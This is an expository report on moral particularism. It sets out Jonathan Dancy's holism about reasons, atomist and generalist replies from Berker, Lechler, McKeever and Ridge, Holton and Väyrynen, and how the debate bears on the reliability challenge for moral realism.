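# Moral particularism and reliable judgment about cases without general principles

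## What principles, verdicts and reliability mean here

Moral particularism is the view that moral thought and judgment do not depend on a suitable supply of moral principles. Its best-known defender is the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Generalists hold that moral truth, knowledge or judgment does depend on principles. Most famous moral philosophers, including Kant and Mill, are generalists. Väyrynen (2011), in *Moral Particularism*, treats the dispute as one about the structure of morality more than its content. For example, a utilitarian and a Kantian can both be generalists even if they disagree about nearly every hard case.

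### Standards and guides

Here, a moral principle is a general statement of finite length that picks out the features that make acts right or wrong and explains why. A true generalization isn't a principle unless it also supports claims about what would have been the case. Suppose every lie told in a certain office last year was wrong. "Lies in this office are wrong" would correctly summarize the year, but it would give no reason to think that one more lie would have been wrong too. If "murder" just means wrongful killing, "murder is wrong" is true by definition, so particularists can accept it and it doesn't support generalism. Particularists can also accept rules of thumb, as long as a good judge could in principle do without them.

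Philosophers have wanted principles to serve as standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, and as guides, which people can follow when deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success in investing is, but it is nearly useless to someone deciding what to buy. "Have a diversified portfolio" is much better advice, though it doesn't explain what success is. Many utilitarians treat their principle (maximize happiness) purely as a standard and expect ordinary people to follow familiar maxims such as keeping promises. Kant seems to have wanted the categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on maxims they could will as universal law, to be both a standard and a guide.

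A principle can guide people without working like an algorithm. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule against vehicles in the park. Somebody has to judge whether a war memorial that includes a Jeep breaks the rule, and generalists readily accept this. Väyrynen counts a principle as a valuable guide if conscientious people act well more reliably with it than without it. Some particularists think principles fail even this fairly modest test.

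### Reasons and verdicts

Suppose Ann has promised to drive her brother to the airport. On the way to pick him up, she finds an injured driver at a car crash with nobody else around. She stops to help, and her brother misses his flight. Her promise counted against stopping, and the driver's injuries counted in favour. Both are contributory reasons, which count for or against an act without settling the matter alone. A verdict is a judgment that a particular act, in its actual circumstances, is right or wrong overall. Here the verdict is presumably that Ann did the right thing. W. D. Ross, the Oxford philosopher who listed what he called "prima facie duties", thought that an outweighed duty stays in force. It can leave something behind, such as regret or a duty to compensate, so Ann may well owe her brother a new ticket.

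Principles can be about either level. An absolute principle is a claim that every act of some type is wrong (or right) overall. A contributory principle is a claim that being of some type counts against an act (or for it), whatever else is true of the act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy points out that two absolute principles that conflict cannot both be true. If all promise-breaking is wrong and all rescuing is right, Ann's act falls under both principles, so one of them must be rejected. Two contributory principles can both apply to Ann's act, but then she has to work out the balance for herself.

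Bentham, Mill and Kant all thought that principles could settle verdicts. Ross thought that principles could capture the contributory reasons, but that the way these reasons combine is too complex and context-dependent for any principle to capture. Dancy doubts that principles can do either, because he accepts holism, the claim that any consideration that is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another.

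### Which particularism

Particularists differ in how strongly they oppose principles. Some say that there are no true moral principles, while others say only that nobody has good reason to believe in any. Richard Holton defends a position in between, on which each moral truth is explained by some principle but no finite set of principles explains them all. There is also a practical version, that people ought not to be guided by principles, whether or not any exist. Dancy has some sympathy with this version too, and describes principles as at best "crutches that a morally sensitive person would not require".

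From here on, this report discusses the form of particularism that Dancy put at the front of *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), which holds that the possibility of moral thought and judgment does not depend on a suitable supply of principles. This is weaker than denying that principles exist. Dancy could accept that morality has some true principles, so long as sound judgment does not rest on them.

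The definition may be too weak to be interesting. A reviewer of *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarked that, taken literally, it makes particularism obviously true. Väyrynen reports that many generalists would grant that someone can think morally without accepting any principles, or even relying on them implicitly, but doubt that such a person would reliably get moral judgments right. So the claim worth arguing about is that people can judge particular cases soundly and reliably without principles.

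Aristotle wrote that moral generalizations hold only "for the most part" and that judgment depends on perception, although scholars still disagree about whether this makes him a particularist. Kant, and later the utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, looked for a supreme principle instead. In 1929 A. C. Ewing argued, on some readings, that the Kantian and consequentialist theories were the only plausible principled ones, that neither was defensible, and that morality was therefore not principled. A year later Ross published the more moderate view that there are principles for contributory reasons but none for verdicts. In the 1950s and 1960s R. M. Hare defended a role for principles, arguing that anyone who makes a moral judgment must be prepared to universalize it, that is, to judge relevantly similar cases the same way. Dancy took this to imply that a reason in one case must be a reason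 in every case, though other philosophers dispute that reading, and presented the conclusions of *Moral Reasons* (1993) as the "mirror image" of Hare's. By then Dancy's colleague David McNaughton, who also drew on John McDowell, had argued for particularism in *Moral Vision*. Dancy's position softened between 1993 and 2004 into the form described above.

### Supervenience and the conditional behind a verdict

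Particularists and generalists mostly agree about supervenience, the claim that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces it with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that no second act could match this one in how much was stolen and how, the customers' trust, what became of the money and every later consequence, and yet be right. In Hare's version, someone who called one act right and another wrong, while insisting that they were alike in every other respect, would make listeners wonder whether the speaker understood those words.

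Supervenience yields a conditional for each case, in a few steps. Let N be a complete non-moral description of Ann's stop at the crash and of the world around it. Suppose that what Ann did was right. Now imagine some other possible act that also fits N but isn't right. It would differ morally from Ann's act with no non-moral difference between them, and supervenience rules that out. So there is no such possible act, and the following holds:

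*Necessarily, for any act x, if x is N, then x is right.*

A statement of this form is a supervenience conditional. There is one for every act that has a moral status at all.

The argument needs a strong version of supervenience because it compares acts across possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone. A weak version compares acts only within a single world, so it allows rightness to go with happiness in one world and with Kant's imperative in another. Most philosophers reject that possibility. Väyrynen (2021), in *Against Moral Contingentism*, describes it as conventional wisdom that pure moral laws, which do not rest on contingent non-moral facts, are necessary. But Cannon (2025), in *Moral Contingentism*, surveys several dissenting views, including a particularist one, on which the fundamental moral facts could have been otherwise.

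A supervenience conditional is not a moral principle, and both sides accept this. The description N contains everything, relevant or not. One of Väyrynen's examples of an irrelevant fact is that someone performed the act east of Hollywood. N may also be far too long for a human being to think, and a conditional that lumps the injured driver together with the weather in Peru does not explain why stopping was right. (Whether all the conditionals taken together must contain a principle is a harder question.)

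The verdict on Ann is contingent. An ambulance might have reached the crash before her, and then stopping might well have been wrong. The conditional would still have been true, but Ann's act would have fallen under a different one. A verdict like this therefore depends on both the contingent facts of the case and a necessary link between those facts and a moral status. Clarke-Doane (2015), in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, gives the example of the invasion of Iraq. Had the invasion not been wrong, it would have differed in some non-moral respect, but the basic moral truths would presumably have been the same.

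### The reliability challenge

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true and that the basic moral facts do not depend on anyone's opinions or practices. The realists discussed here also think that moral facts are not natural facts and do not cause anything. Schechter's *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism* describes this position as having two further commitments. The first is that people could have been hugely mistaken about morality. The second is that they are in fact reliable, which in this debate means that, at least after reflection and discussion, their moral beliefs are true considerably more often than chance would predict.

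The problem with this combination was first noticed in the philosophy of mathematics. In 1973 Paul Benacerraf asked how anyone could know about numbers, since numbers cause nothing and a theory popular at the time held that knowledge requires a causal connection with the thing known. Philosophers have since mostly dropped that theory. People know that tomorrow's newspaper will appear, for example, although the newspaper has not caused their belief. In 1989 Hartry Field restated the problem without the theory. He asked how to explain the reliability of mathematical beliefs, whatever reasons people might have for holding them. Lutz, in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, quotes Field's comparison with a person whose beliefs about a remote village in Nepal are supposedly nearly all true, although no mechanism connects the person with the village. Field wrote that we should believe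 such a thing "only as a last resort".

David Enoch applied the worry to ethics in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, and then in the book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). Michael Huemer had already noticed that it would generalize, and Enoch offered it as the best way to understand Sharon Street's argument that, if realism were true, evolution could have led people to true moral beliefs only by coincidence. Realists believe that moral judgments and moral truths tend to match. But the truths cannot have caused the judgments, because they cause nothing, and the judgments cannot have made the truths, because the truths are independent of them. This leaves a striking correlation with no obvious explanation, and the reliability challenge is the demand that moral realists supply one.

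Schechter uses a hundred coin tosses to illustrate why the match needs explaining. A hundred heads in a row is no less probable than any particular jumble of heads and tails, but only the hundred heads calls for an explanation. Widespread moral accuracy seems more like the hundred heads. Schechter thinks that failing to explain it would count against realism, though other considerations might outweigh this. Field drew a harsher conclusion about mathematics, where he argued that if the explanation is impossible in principle, that tends to undermine belief in mathematical objects. Lutz thinks that philosophers have misclassified the challenge, and that it concerns what realism can explain, much like the complaint that realists cannot explain supervenience, and has little to do with knowledge as such.

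Schechter also separates the question of how people's ways of forming moral beliefs produce true ones from the question of how people came to have ways that do this. Schechter thinks the challenge is really about the second question, since plausible answers to the first are available. But a particularist can't use Schechter's sample answer, which is that people implicitly hold roughly correct moral principles and apply them to cases.

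### Sensitivity and safety

Someone could form a run of true beliefs by luck. Philosophers use two further notions to describe what such a person lacks, and both concern what would or could have happened as well as what did happen.

A belief is sensitive when the person would not hold it if it were false. Ernest Sosa describes someone who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of an apartment building and a little later believes that it is in the basement. The belief is true, but it is not sensitive, because the person would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged on the way down. Many philosophers think that the person still knows where the bag is, and conclude from the case that knowledge does not require sensitivity.

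A belief is safe if the person could not easily have formed a false belief in the same way. Suppose a clock stopped yesterday at ten past three, and someone happens to glance at it today at exactly ten past three. Their belief about the time is true but not safe, because a glance five minutes later would have given them a false one. The belief about the rubbish is safe, provided that bags hardly ever get stuck.

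Tests of reliability apply differently to verdicts and necessary truths. The verdict "Ann did the right thing" could have been false, so we can ask what people would have believed if it had been. A supervenience conditional, if true, could not have been false, so a belief in it automatically counts as sensitive on the standard semantics for counterfactuals. The belief could still be unsafe, as Clarke-Doane defines safety, because someone might easily have come to believe a different, false conditional.

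If people can judge particular cases reliably without principles, as particularists say, does that give realists the explanation they need to answer the reliability challenge, or is it one more thing they have to explain? It is also possible to build a machine-learning system whose only moral training consists of cases labelled with verdicts. Does such a system judge in the way that particularists say people can?

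## Dancy's case for moral judgment without principles

Dancy argues that people can judge well without principles. If a consideration can count for an act in one case and against it in another, a list of what counts for or against an act will keep giving wrong answers, and good judges must rely on something else. Dancy has defended versions of this view since the early 1980s, in papers such as "Ethical Particularism and Morally Relevant Properties" (1983) and then in *Moral Reasons* and *Ethics Without Principles*. The early work relied on examples. Since about 2000 Dancy has relied more on a general argument about reasons of every kind, but the examples are still the easiest introduction to the view.

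### The borrowed book

One example from *Moral Reasons* is about a borrowed book. Suppose Ben borrows a book from Clara, which gives him a reason to return it to her. He then learns that Clara stole it from the library. According to Dancy, Ben now has no reason at all to return it to her.

"No reason at all" is a strong claim. Ross could say that Ben still has some duty to return the book to Clara, and that a bigger duty to the library outweighs it. That would make the case like Ann's, whose promise to her brother still counted even though she was right to stop at the crash. But Ann may owe her brother a new ticket, while Ben doesn't seem to owe Clara anything if he takes the book straight back to the library. This suggests that the borrowing has stopped counting. (Anyone who thinks that Ben owes Clara at least a warning will be less convinced.)

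Dancy needs terms for facts that affect how other facts count as reasons, and Selim Berker's seminar handout *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013) lists these terms. Ordinarily, Ben's reason to return the book is that he borrowed it from Clara. This is a reason only because the book is hers to lend, so her owning it is an enabler, a background condition that lets another fact be a reason. If she stole the book, that fact is a disabler, because it stops the borrowing from being a reason.

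Other facts change only how much a reason weighs. If this is Clara's only copy, the borrowing may count for more, which would make the lack of other copies an intensifier. If she has three more copies at home and has forgotten about this one, that is an attenuator, which weakens the reason without removing it. In Ann's case, the absence of anyone else was an intensifier, because it made the driver's injuries a stronger reason to stop. Berker adds "flippers", which turn what would have been a reason for an act into a reason against it, and points out that there could also be enablers of enablers, attenuators of intensifiers and so on.

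### The argument from holism

Holism is a claim about every reason, so one example can't establish it. Dancy's broader argument begins outside ethics. Suppose something looks red to me. Normally that is a reason to believe that it is red. But if I know that a drug I took has swapped red and blue in my vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Dancy insists in his encyclopedia entry that looking red is then no reason at all to believe that the thing is red, rather than a reason that is outweighed.

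Reasons for action seem to vary in the same way. That something is against the law is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it, as a protest against a law that interferes with private life. In art, a metaphor that works in one poem may be trite in another. The whole argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Outside ethics, reasons are holistic.
2. Moral reasons are no exception.
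3. So no finite set of principles captures which non-moral features are moral reasons, and for what.
4. No finite formula captures how those reasons combine into a verdict, either.
5. So sound moral judgment does not depend on principles.

Dancy argues for some of these steps much more than for others. He supports step 1 mostly with examples, plus the remark that "nobody" has ever thought of denying holism about reasons for belief. Berker disputes this in his handout. Some epistemologists would say that the person who took the drug still has a reason to believe that the thing is red, and that knowing about the drug gives them a stronger reason against believing it. The drug case may also be atypical, since it is much harder to imagine what could reverse my reasons for believing that 1 + 2 = 3, or that I exist. Dancy says that nobody has ever really debated holism about ordinary, non-moral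 reasons for action, which is closer to assuming it than arguing for it.

Step 2 is a presumption. Dancy argues that nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones, so it would be strange if moral reasons had a logic of their own. This puts the burden of proof on generalists but doesn't show that they can't meet it. Dancy also gives examples from within ethics. That an act would give someone pleasure usually counts in its favour, but when Little Joe squishes worms for fun, his pleasure seems to make things worse. If I promise not to keep my next three promises, it is hard to see how my having promised could count in the usual way. Some generalists would disagree about such cases. A hedonistic utilitarian would say that Joe's pleasure does count in favour of squishing the worms, and that people dislike Joe rather than his pleasure.

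The comparison with other fields may even help generalists. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Timothy Chappell imagines explaining to a doctor that a man inhaled chloroform, the vapour reached his brain and he passed out. The doctor would accept this explanation, but would question a similar story about the vapours of honey, because honey doesn't normally make people pass out. Chappell concludes that the chloroform story explains what happened only because chloroform usually has this effect, even though something else in the mix could have cancelled it. If moral explanation is like other explanation, it should rest on regularities too.

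Dancy answers that such regularities aren't principles. For Dancy, a principle has to determine and explain the moral status of every action, and people have to be able to learn it and use it in new cases. Chappell objects that almost nobody believes in principles like that. Even Elizabeth Anscombe, whom Chappell calls an "arch-generalist", would count as a particularist by this standard.

Step 3 goes further than holism. Holism implies that reasons can vary, but many generalists reply that a finite set of principles might describe this variation. Step 4 has the least support. Particularists deny that people simply add up the pros and cons, and Dancy writes that it is "variability all the way down", but denying that reasons add up is much weaker than denying that any finite formula combines them.

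### Could the reason be bigger?

Atomists hold that a genuine reason counts the same way wherever it appears. They can explain the book case without holism. On their view, Ben's full reason for returning an ordinary book is that he borrowed it from Clara and she rightfully owned it. Clara never rightfully owned the stolen book, so Ben only thought he had a reason to return it, and no reason changed its role when he learned about the theft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Jonathan Bennett, Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz as defenders of views like this, on which Dancy's enablers are parts of a larger "whole" reason.

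Dancy replies with the example of a promise. My having promised to do something counts in favour of doing it, but perhaps not if the thing is immoral. So the atomist says the real reason is that I promised to do it and it isn't immoral. A forced promise may not count either, so the atomist adds that nobody forced me to promise. The atomist can keep adding conditions until nobody can think of another counterexample.

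But Dancy thinks the atomist's long statement isn't itself a reason. The fact that nobody forced me to promise allows my promise to count in favour of doing what I promised, but doesn't itself count in favour of doing it. The long statement guarantees that it contains a reason, and Dancy sees no need for every reason to have such a guarantee.

This works better for promises than for the book. If Ben had found Clara's book on a bus, her owning it would have been a good reason to give it to her. So her ownership looks like more than a background condition, and including it in Ben's reason for returning what he borrowed is natural. Dancy could reply that the same fact is a reason in one case and an enabler in another, as a holist would expect. An atomist won't accept this without an independent way to tell which role a fact has.

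Berker's handout also gives atomists an answer to Dancy's complaint about promises. Dancy accuses them of adding an enabler to a reason and calling the combination a reason. They can reply that the fact without the enabler was never a reason, so they haven't added an enabler to a reason.

Dancy also warns that the atomist's reason could grow to include all, or nearly all, of the act's non-moral features. It would then be about as useless for deciding what to do as a supervenience conditional. Berker doubts that the reason would grow this large, because it is hard to think of more than three or four enablers for any of Dancy's cases. Dancy can still say that nothing guarantees a short list, but that supports only the weaker conclusion that a consideration doesn't have to be invariant to be a reason. Berker thinks this is partly why Dancy moved to the more cautious form of particularism.

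Atomists face a problem if they treat reasons as large bundles of facts. The Stanford entry reports A. W. Price's worry that the same reason may then hardly ever occur twice, and that it becomes doubtful that people act for reasons at all. For example, someone returning a book to a friend does it because they borrowed it, and has probably never considered whether the friend is a thief.

### Reasons that may never vary

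Generalists can also allow that many reasons vary, as long as the varying reasons depend on deeper ones that don't. Dancy's example is going to London because his son Hugh is expecting him. Hugh's expectation is sometimes a reason to go and sometimes not. Ross could say that it is a reason only when it connects to something that is always a reason, such as a promise to visit.

Crisp once proposed that the virtues supply these fixed reasons, so that an act's being honest, just or generous always counts in its favour. Dancy replies that it might be considerate to wipe the sweat off a torturer's brow as he works, but this doesn't seem to be any reason to do it.

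Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples all involve non-ultimate reasons, and suggests a principle that is harder to counter: if an act causes suffering to a non-rational being, that always counts against it. Suppose a vet has to hurt a dog to set its broken leg. The vet should go ahead, but the dog's pain still counts against doing so, and the vet should use an anaesthetic if there is one.

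Restricting the principle to non-rational beings avoids some of the usual counterexamples. Dancy once argued that if every right action pained Satan, his pain would be no reason against acting rightly. A dog can't be pained by the rightness of an act, and it can't deserve to suffer. Maybe someone will find a case in which a dog's suffering doesn't count, but Crisp's candidate looks much less open to counterexamples than promising or pleasure.

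Dancy has already conceded something close to this. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, quotes Dancy as allowing a "privileged few" reasons that don't vary, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain. Dancy explains that these reasons are invariant because of their particular content, not because they are reasons. Berker objects that this makes holism too easy to accept. A utilitarian who believes that pleasure and pain are the only reasons, and that they always count the same way, could still be a holist by attributing their invariance to their content.

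The concession weakens the argument, because step 3 can't rest on the claim that all reasons vary if some never do. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss a weak particularism of this kind, on which some reasons vary and others don't. But Dancy's 2004 thesis allows a few exceptions. To refute it, generalists would have to show that moral thought depends on invariant reasons, and the example of the dog at the vet's doesn't show that.

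### From reasons to verdicts

Berker's main objection in *Particular Reasons* is that steps 3 and 4 together leave particularists with no clear idea of what a reason is. Berker describes a three-level picture, accepted by most particularists, in which non-moral facts determine which reasons there are, and the reasons determine which acts are right or wrong. So there must be a mathematical function that takes the directions and weights of all the reasons in a situation and gives a verdict on each available act. Particularists think nobody could write this function down in finite form. Berker asks what they can then mean by saying a fact "counts in favour" of an act.

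They might mean that the fact would settle the matter if it were the only relevant one. But if that is true of a fact in one case, it is true of it in every case, so a fact that is a reason in one case would be a reason in all of them. Holists can't accept this. Dancy separately objects that the test is trivial, because any feature would decide the issue if it were the only *relevant* one. He also compares it to measuring a footballer's contribution to a win by imagining the match with no other players on the pitch.

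Or they might mean that the act would be less right without the fact. Dancy rejects this too. A favour can be good partly because it is for a friend, even though the same favour for a stranger would have been better.

That leaves the natural idea that a reason for an act pushes the verdict towards "right" and a reason against it pushes towards "wrong". Berker argues that this makes sense only if reasons combine in certain ways. Suppose that two features provide reasons, with weights *r*₁ and *r*₂. A positive number is a reason for the act and a negative number is a reason against it. Let *t* be the total reason in favour of the act, and suppose that the right act is the one with the highest total. Here are four ways to work out *t*:

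- *t* = *r*₁ + *r*₂
- *t* = *r*₁³ + *r*₂
- *t* = *r*₁² + *r*₂
- *t* = *r*₁ × *r*₂

The first two functions are fine, since a negative number is still negative after cubing. With the third, a reason against the act with a weight of −3 adds 9 to the case for it. With the fourth, two reasons against the act, weighted −3 and −2, multiply to give 6 in its favour. It no longer makes sense to call these reasons "against" the act. Berker calls a function quasi-additive if every reason makes a discernible contribution in its own direction, and points out that most possible functions aren't like this. So particularists seem to need a function that nobody can write down but that they somehow know to be quasi-additive. Berker compares this to insisting that no finite formula gives a certain endless decimal while claiming to know that a 1 never directly follows a 0 in it.

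Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that a function can be quasi-additive without being finitely expressible. Suppose that in some situations the weights add up, while in others the reasons against an act count double, and no finite rule determines which method applies where. With a reason of weight 5 for an act and a reason of weight 3 against it, the total is 2 by the first method and −1 by the second. On either method, the reason for the act raises the total and the reason against lowers it.

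Adding a reason for an act can weaken the case for it if the new reason also changes how the weights combine. Suppose a reason of weight 5 favours the act, a reason of weight 4 opposes it, and the weights simply add up, for a total of 1. If a new reason of weight 1 in favour also makes reasons against the act count double, the total becomes 6 − 8, or −2. Lechler's function works only if this never happens, and a particularist who thinks that anything can depend on context may struggle to rule it out.

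Lechler also replies that particularists don't need to know this about the function as a whole, because they can see which way a reason pushes in the situation in front of them. If reasons have behaved properly in every case particularists have considered, that is some evidence that reasons generally do. This seems fair, since people understood what it meant to push a cart long before anyone had a general theory of forces.

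However, Dancy says that reasons sometimes do push the wrong way. He compares them to rats, which may turn on each other even when they are supposed to be on the same side. He also mentions the joke about a restaurant where the food is terrible and the portions are too small. Lechler doesn't think the joke works, because small portions aren't a drawback when the food is terrible, and uses the example of a bar with live music instead.

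We like background music, so the live music is a reason to go. Then we learn that the musicians are bad, which is a reason not to go. Then we learn that they play folk. We don't much like folk, so that is another reason not to go, but we also mind bad playing less in folk music. With invented numbers, the live music counts 2 in favour and the bad playing 6 against, for a total of −4. Learning that the music is folk adds 1 against but cuts the weight of the bad playing from 6 to 3, so the total rises to −2, and going looks better even though the new fact is itself a reason against it.

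Lechler explains this by separating what a fact contributes as a reason from what it does to other reasons. As a reason, the folk music still counts against going. It helps the case for going only because it is also an attenuator. Berker could accept this, since Berker's function uses the weights after any attenuation. Lechler thinks the remaining disagreement is about how people reason. On Berker's picture, they fix every weight before combining them, whereas on Dancy's, they take in one consideration at a time and may revise earlier weights as they go.

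Lechler's replies make it plausible that particularists can talk about reasons without contradicting themselves, but they don't supply the missing argument for step 4. Particularists could drop that step, but they would then have to accept principles about how reasons combine. More radically, Berker suggests that they could stop talking about individual reasons and say that the whole situation makes an act right or wrong. But they would then lose their main argument, the argument from holism, because it is about individual reasons.

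### Judging without principles

Even if the first four steps are right, it doesn't follow that people can judge well without principles. The facts about reasons might be too complicated for anyone to get right. Dancy therefore needs an account of what a good judge knows.

Dancy models moral understanding on knowing what a word means. Someone who understands "and" can understand it in "two and two make four", in "John and Mary lifted the boulder", and in "And what do you think you are doing?", said to a child downstairs in the middle of the night. Dancy doubts that these uses share a core meaning, and says that someone who knew only the logician's "and" wouldn't be a competent speaker of English. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty knows a range of differences that an act's being cruel can make, and can recognise new ones. Dancy holds that this basic knowledge, of what counts as a reason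 for what, is a priori.

Other cases still matter on this account. If Ben once returned a borrowed coat and later found out that it was stolen, he has learned that it can matter where a thing came from. He may think "it mattered there, so it might matter here", and check whether it does, but he can't conclude that it *must* matter here. Two people who disagree about the book can also argue by comparing it with simpler cases. And if Ben says "it's stolen, so I shouldn't give it back to her", Dancy thinks he is just stating what makes it wrong to give the book back, not applying a hidden principle about stolen goods.

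Critics say that rational people have to be consistent, and that consistency means treating the same feature as the same reason every time. Dancy replies that beliefs are consistent if they can all be true together, and asks why moral judgments should meet a higher standard. Dancy finds it harder to explain how people learn from moral experience. A teenager who comes to see the point of being tactful on one occasion can be tactful on others. Generalists can say that the teenager has learned a principle. Dancy suggests instead that past cases show people what to look out for without determining the answer in a new case. This describes what the teenager has learned, but does little to explain how the teenager could learn it from one occasion.

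Temptation is another problem. If any fact might turn out to be a disabler, Ben can probably find one whenever he wants to keep a book, such as that Clara is rich or never finished it. Dancy admits that this worry about special pleading is real. Chappell thinks preventing special pleading is a large part of what principles are for, because people who tell themselves "I won't lie to my husband, end of story" have stopped looking for excuses. Chappell also thinks that a complex society needs shared principles so that people know what to expect from each other. Dancy answers that we can rely on people "by and large to do what is right in the circumstances", and says that the claim that principles stop people from backsliding is empirical and has little evidence behind it. But whether people without principles would mostly do the right thing is also an empirical question.

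## Generalist replies: principles that allow for context

Many generalists accept Dancy's premise that reasons vary with context but deny that it rules out a finite set of principles. This is a central point of Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge's book *Principled Ethics* (2006), and Väyrynen makes it too. They argue that a principle can include the context as well as the reason.

### Pleasure and malice

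One of Väyrynen's examples is the principle that an act's promoting pleasure is a reason to do it, unless the pleasure is sadistic. A stricter version, on which malicious pleasure counts against an act, is easy to write as a formula. Let *p* be 1 if an act gives someone pleasure and 0 if it doesn't. Let *m* be 1 if the pleasure is malicious, like a bully's enjoyment of a victim's tears, and 0 if it isn't. Then pleasure's contribution to the case for the act is:

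*c* = *p*(1 − 2*m*)

When friends enjoy a picnic, *p* is 1 and *m* is 0, so *c* is 1. When the bully enjoys the tears, *p* and *m* are both 1, so *c* is −1. When nobody enjoys anything, *c* is 0. Pleasure counts in favour of the picnic and against the bullying, as a holist would expect. Yet the formula is finite and has no exceptions, and someone who had learned it could apply it to acts they had never encountered. The formula only has to be coherent, not true, to show that reasons can vary with context while a principle captures how they vary.

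An atomist could use the same formula, because *p*(1 − 2*m*) equals *p*(1 − *m*) − *pm*. On this version, innocent pleasure is always a reason for an act and malicious pleasure is always a reason against it. Väyrynen (2018), in *Reasons and Moral Principles*, discusses a similar pair of principles about promises. He suggests that they could differ as explanations even if they agree about every case, since the absence of coercion may play a different role from the promise itself. Generalists can still accept either version, because both are principles.

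Kant may have been a holist of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKeever and Ridge read him as holding that advancing someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when the happiness, and the way of getting it, are consistent with the categorical imperative. A swindler's pleasure in his takings would then be no reason at all to let him keep them, rather than a small reason that others outweigh. If this reading is right, one of the most famous generalists already accepted that reasons vary with context while holding an exceptionless principle.

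The same approach works for any finite number of relevant features. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and someone could in theory write down what pleasure contributes in each. A table like that might explain nothing, in which case it wouldn't be a principle. But holism alone doesn't imply that there are infinitely many relevant features or that their interaction has no general explanation, so a particularist who argues from holism has to add one of these claims.

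Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, finds this so obvious that he thinks Dancy's real target must be something else, though Dancy admits to having sometimes been "rash enough" to say that holism makes principles impossible. Schroeder suggests that the target is the idea that nothing can be a reason unless something is intrinsically a reason, meaning a reason in its own right and so in all circumstances. Ross held a view like this about prima facie duties, but general theories don't need it. For example, some people believe that every wrong act is wrong because God forbids it. On their theory, not even disobeying God is wrong in itself, yet the theory covers every possible wrong act. If Schroeder is right, Dancy may have a good case against Ross but has a much weaker one against principles in general.

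### Cosmic accidents

Dancy replies that even if holism is consistent with principles, it would be a "cosmic accident" if reasons varied in a way that principles could capture. Scrabble tiles dropped from a bag might spell a sentence, but nobody should expect them to. Likewise, it would be odd for moral philosophers to spend centuries looking for principles that could exist only by luck.

Generalists answer that this depends on what moral properties are. Suppose that being good just is being non-malicious pleasure, as being water is being H₂O. Then it is no accident that pleasure is good except when malicious, just as it is no accident that every glass of water contains hydrogen.

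The moral realists who face the reliability challenge can't give this answer, because they deny that moral properties are natural. But they can question the word "accident". If basic moral truths are necessary, as most philosophers think, the pattern in our reasons could not have been different. Dancy could still object that nothing explains the pattern, but the same objection would apply to the simpler principle that pleasure always counts in an act's favour, so holism doesn't cause the problem. Some non-naturalists, including Enoch and Gideon Rosen, hold that principles help to make particular acts right or wrong, much as a statute helps to make an act illegal. Berker disagrees. He thinks that the non-moral facts alone make acts right or wrong, and that principles only refer to those facts. Dancy would have to refute views like Enoch's and Rosen's before calling principles accidents, and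 holism doesn't refute them.

### Principles that allow exceptions

Generalists who develop this reply must decide how to handle exceptions. They could try to list them all in the principle, much as an atomist lists in the reason the conditions under which a promise counts. This works only if someone could eventually complete the list. McKeever and Ridge think the list must be finite, because otherwise nobody could judge wisely in new situations.

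Other philosophers allow principles to have unlisted exceptions, but they have to avoid hedges that make a principle trivial. "Breaking promises is wrong, except when it isn't" is true, but it doesn't explain why any broken promise is wrong.

Richard Holton adds a clause to each principle, so that "lying is wrong" is short for "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong". "That's it" means that no other moral principle supersedes this one, given the facts. Suppose you lie to a murderer about where your friend is hiding. A principle about protecting innocent people supersedes the one about lying, so "that's it" is false. The principle about lying is still true, but nothing follows from it about this lie.

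Holton's "that's it" clause isn't trivial, because it refers to other principles and not to the verdict. But anyone who uses a principle with this clause has to know that nothing supersedes the principle, and Holton thinks no finite set of principles covers every case. They couldn't check the clause by working through a list, so they would need the kind of judgment that particularists describe.

Mark Lance and Margaret Little use the idea of privileged conditions instead. On their account, "lying is wrong" means roughly that lying is wrong in normal or otherwise privileged conditions, and exceptions occur when those conditions don't hold. Something can be normal in this sense without being usual. Fish eggs, for example, normally turn into fish, even if the vast majority never do.

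Lance and Little discuss the board game Diplomacy, in which players make alliances and lie about them without wronging each other. Holton would need a superseding principle to explain this, whereas Lance and Little can say that the ordinary objection to lying has lost its point. They also think the exception depends on the rule. You can understand why ordinary lies are wrong without knowing anything about Diplomacy, but to understand why lies in Diplomacy are acceptable, you have to know that the players agreed to the game in a setting where lying had its usual significance.

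McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, object that Lance and Little's account doesn't pick out any special class of reasons. Any fact that is a reason in some cases but not in others is reliably a reason in conditions where its enablers are present and its disablers are absent. Lance and Little therefore need to explain what makes some of these conditions privileged.

Väyrynen (2009), in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, tries to explain what makes an exception permissible. One of his examples, from the later article, is a government policy that is bad because it makes people's well-being less equal. Inequality may be bad because it is unfair, or because it doesn't benefit everyone. If so, inequality that is fair, or that leaves everyone better off, may not be bad, because it lacks what usually makes inequality bad. Väyrynen's hedged principles include this underlying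 reason, which explains both the ordinary cases and the exceptions, so people can understand the principles without knowing a list of exceptions.

This seems to work for Ben's borrowed book. Borrowing a book normally gives him a reason to return it to the lender, plausibly because lenders are entitled to get their things back. Clara isn't entitled to the library's book, so borrowing it from her gives him no such reason. Someone who understood this could work out what to do if Clara had found the book on a train, even if they had never considered that exception.

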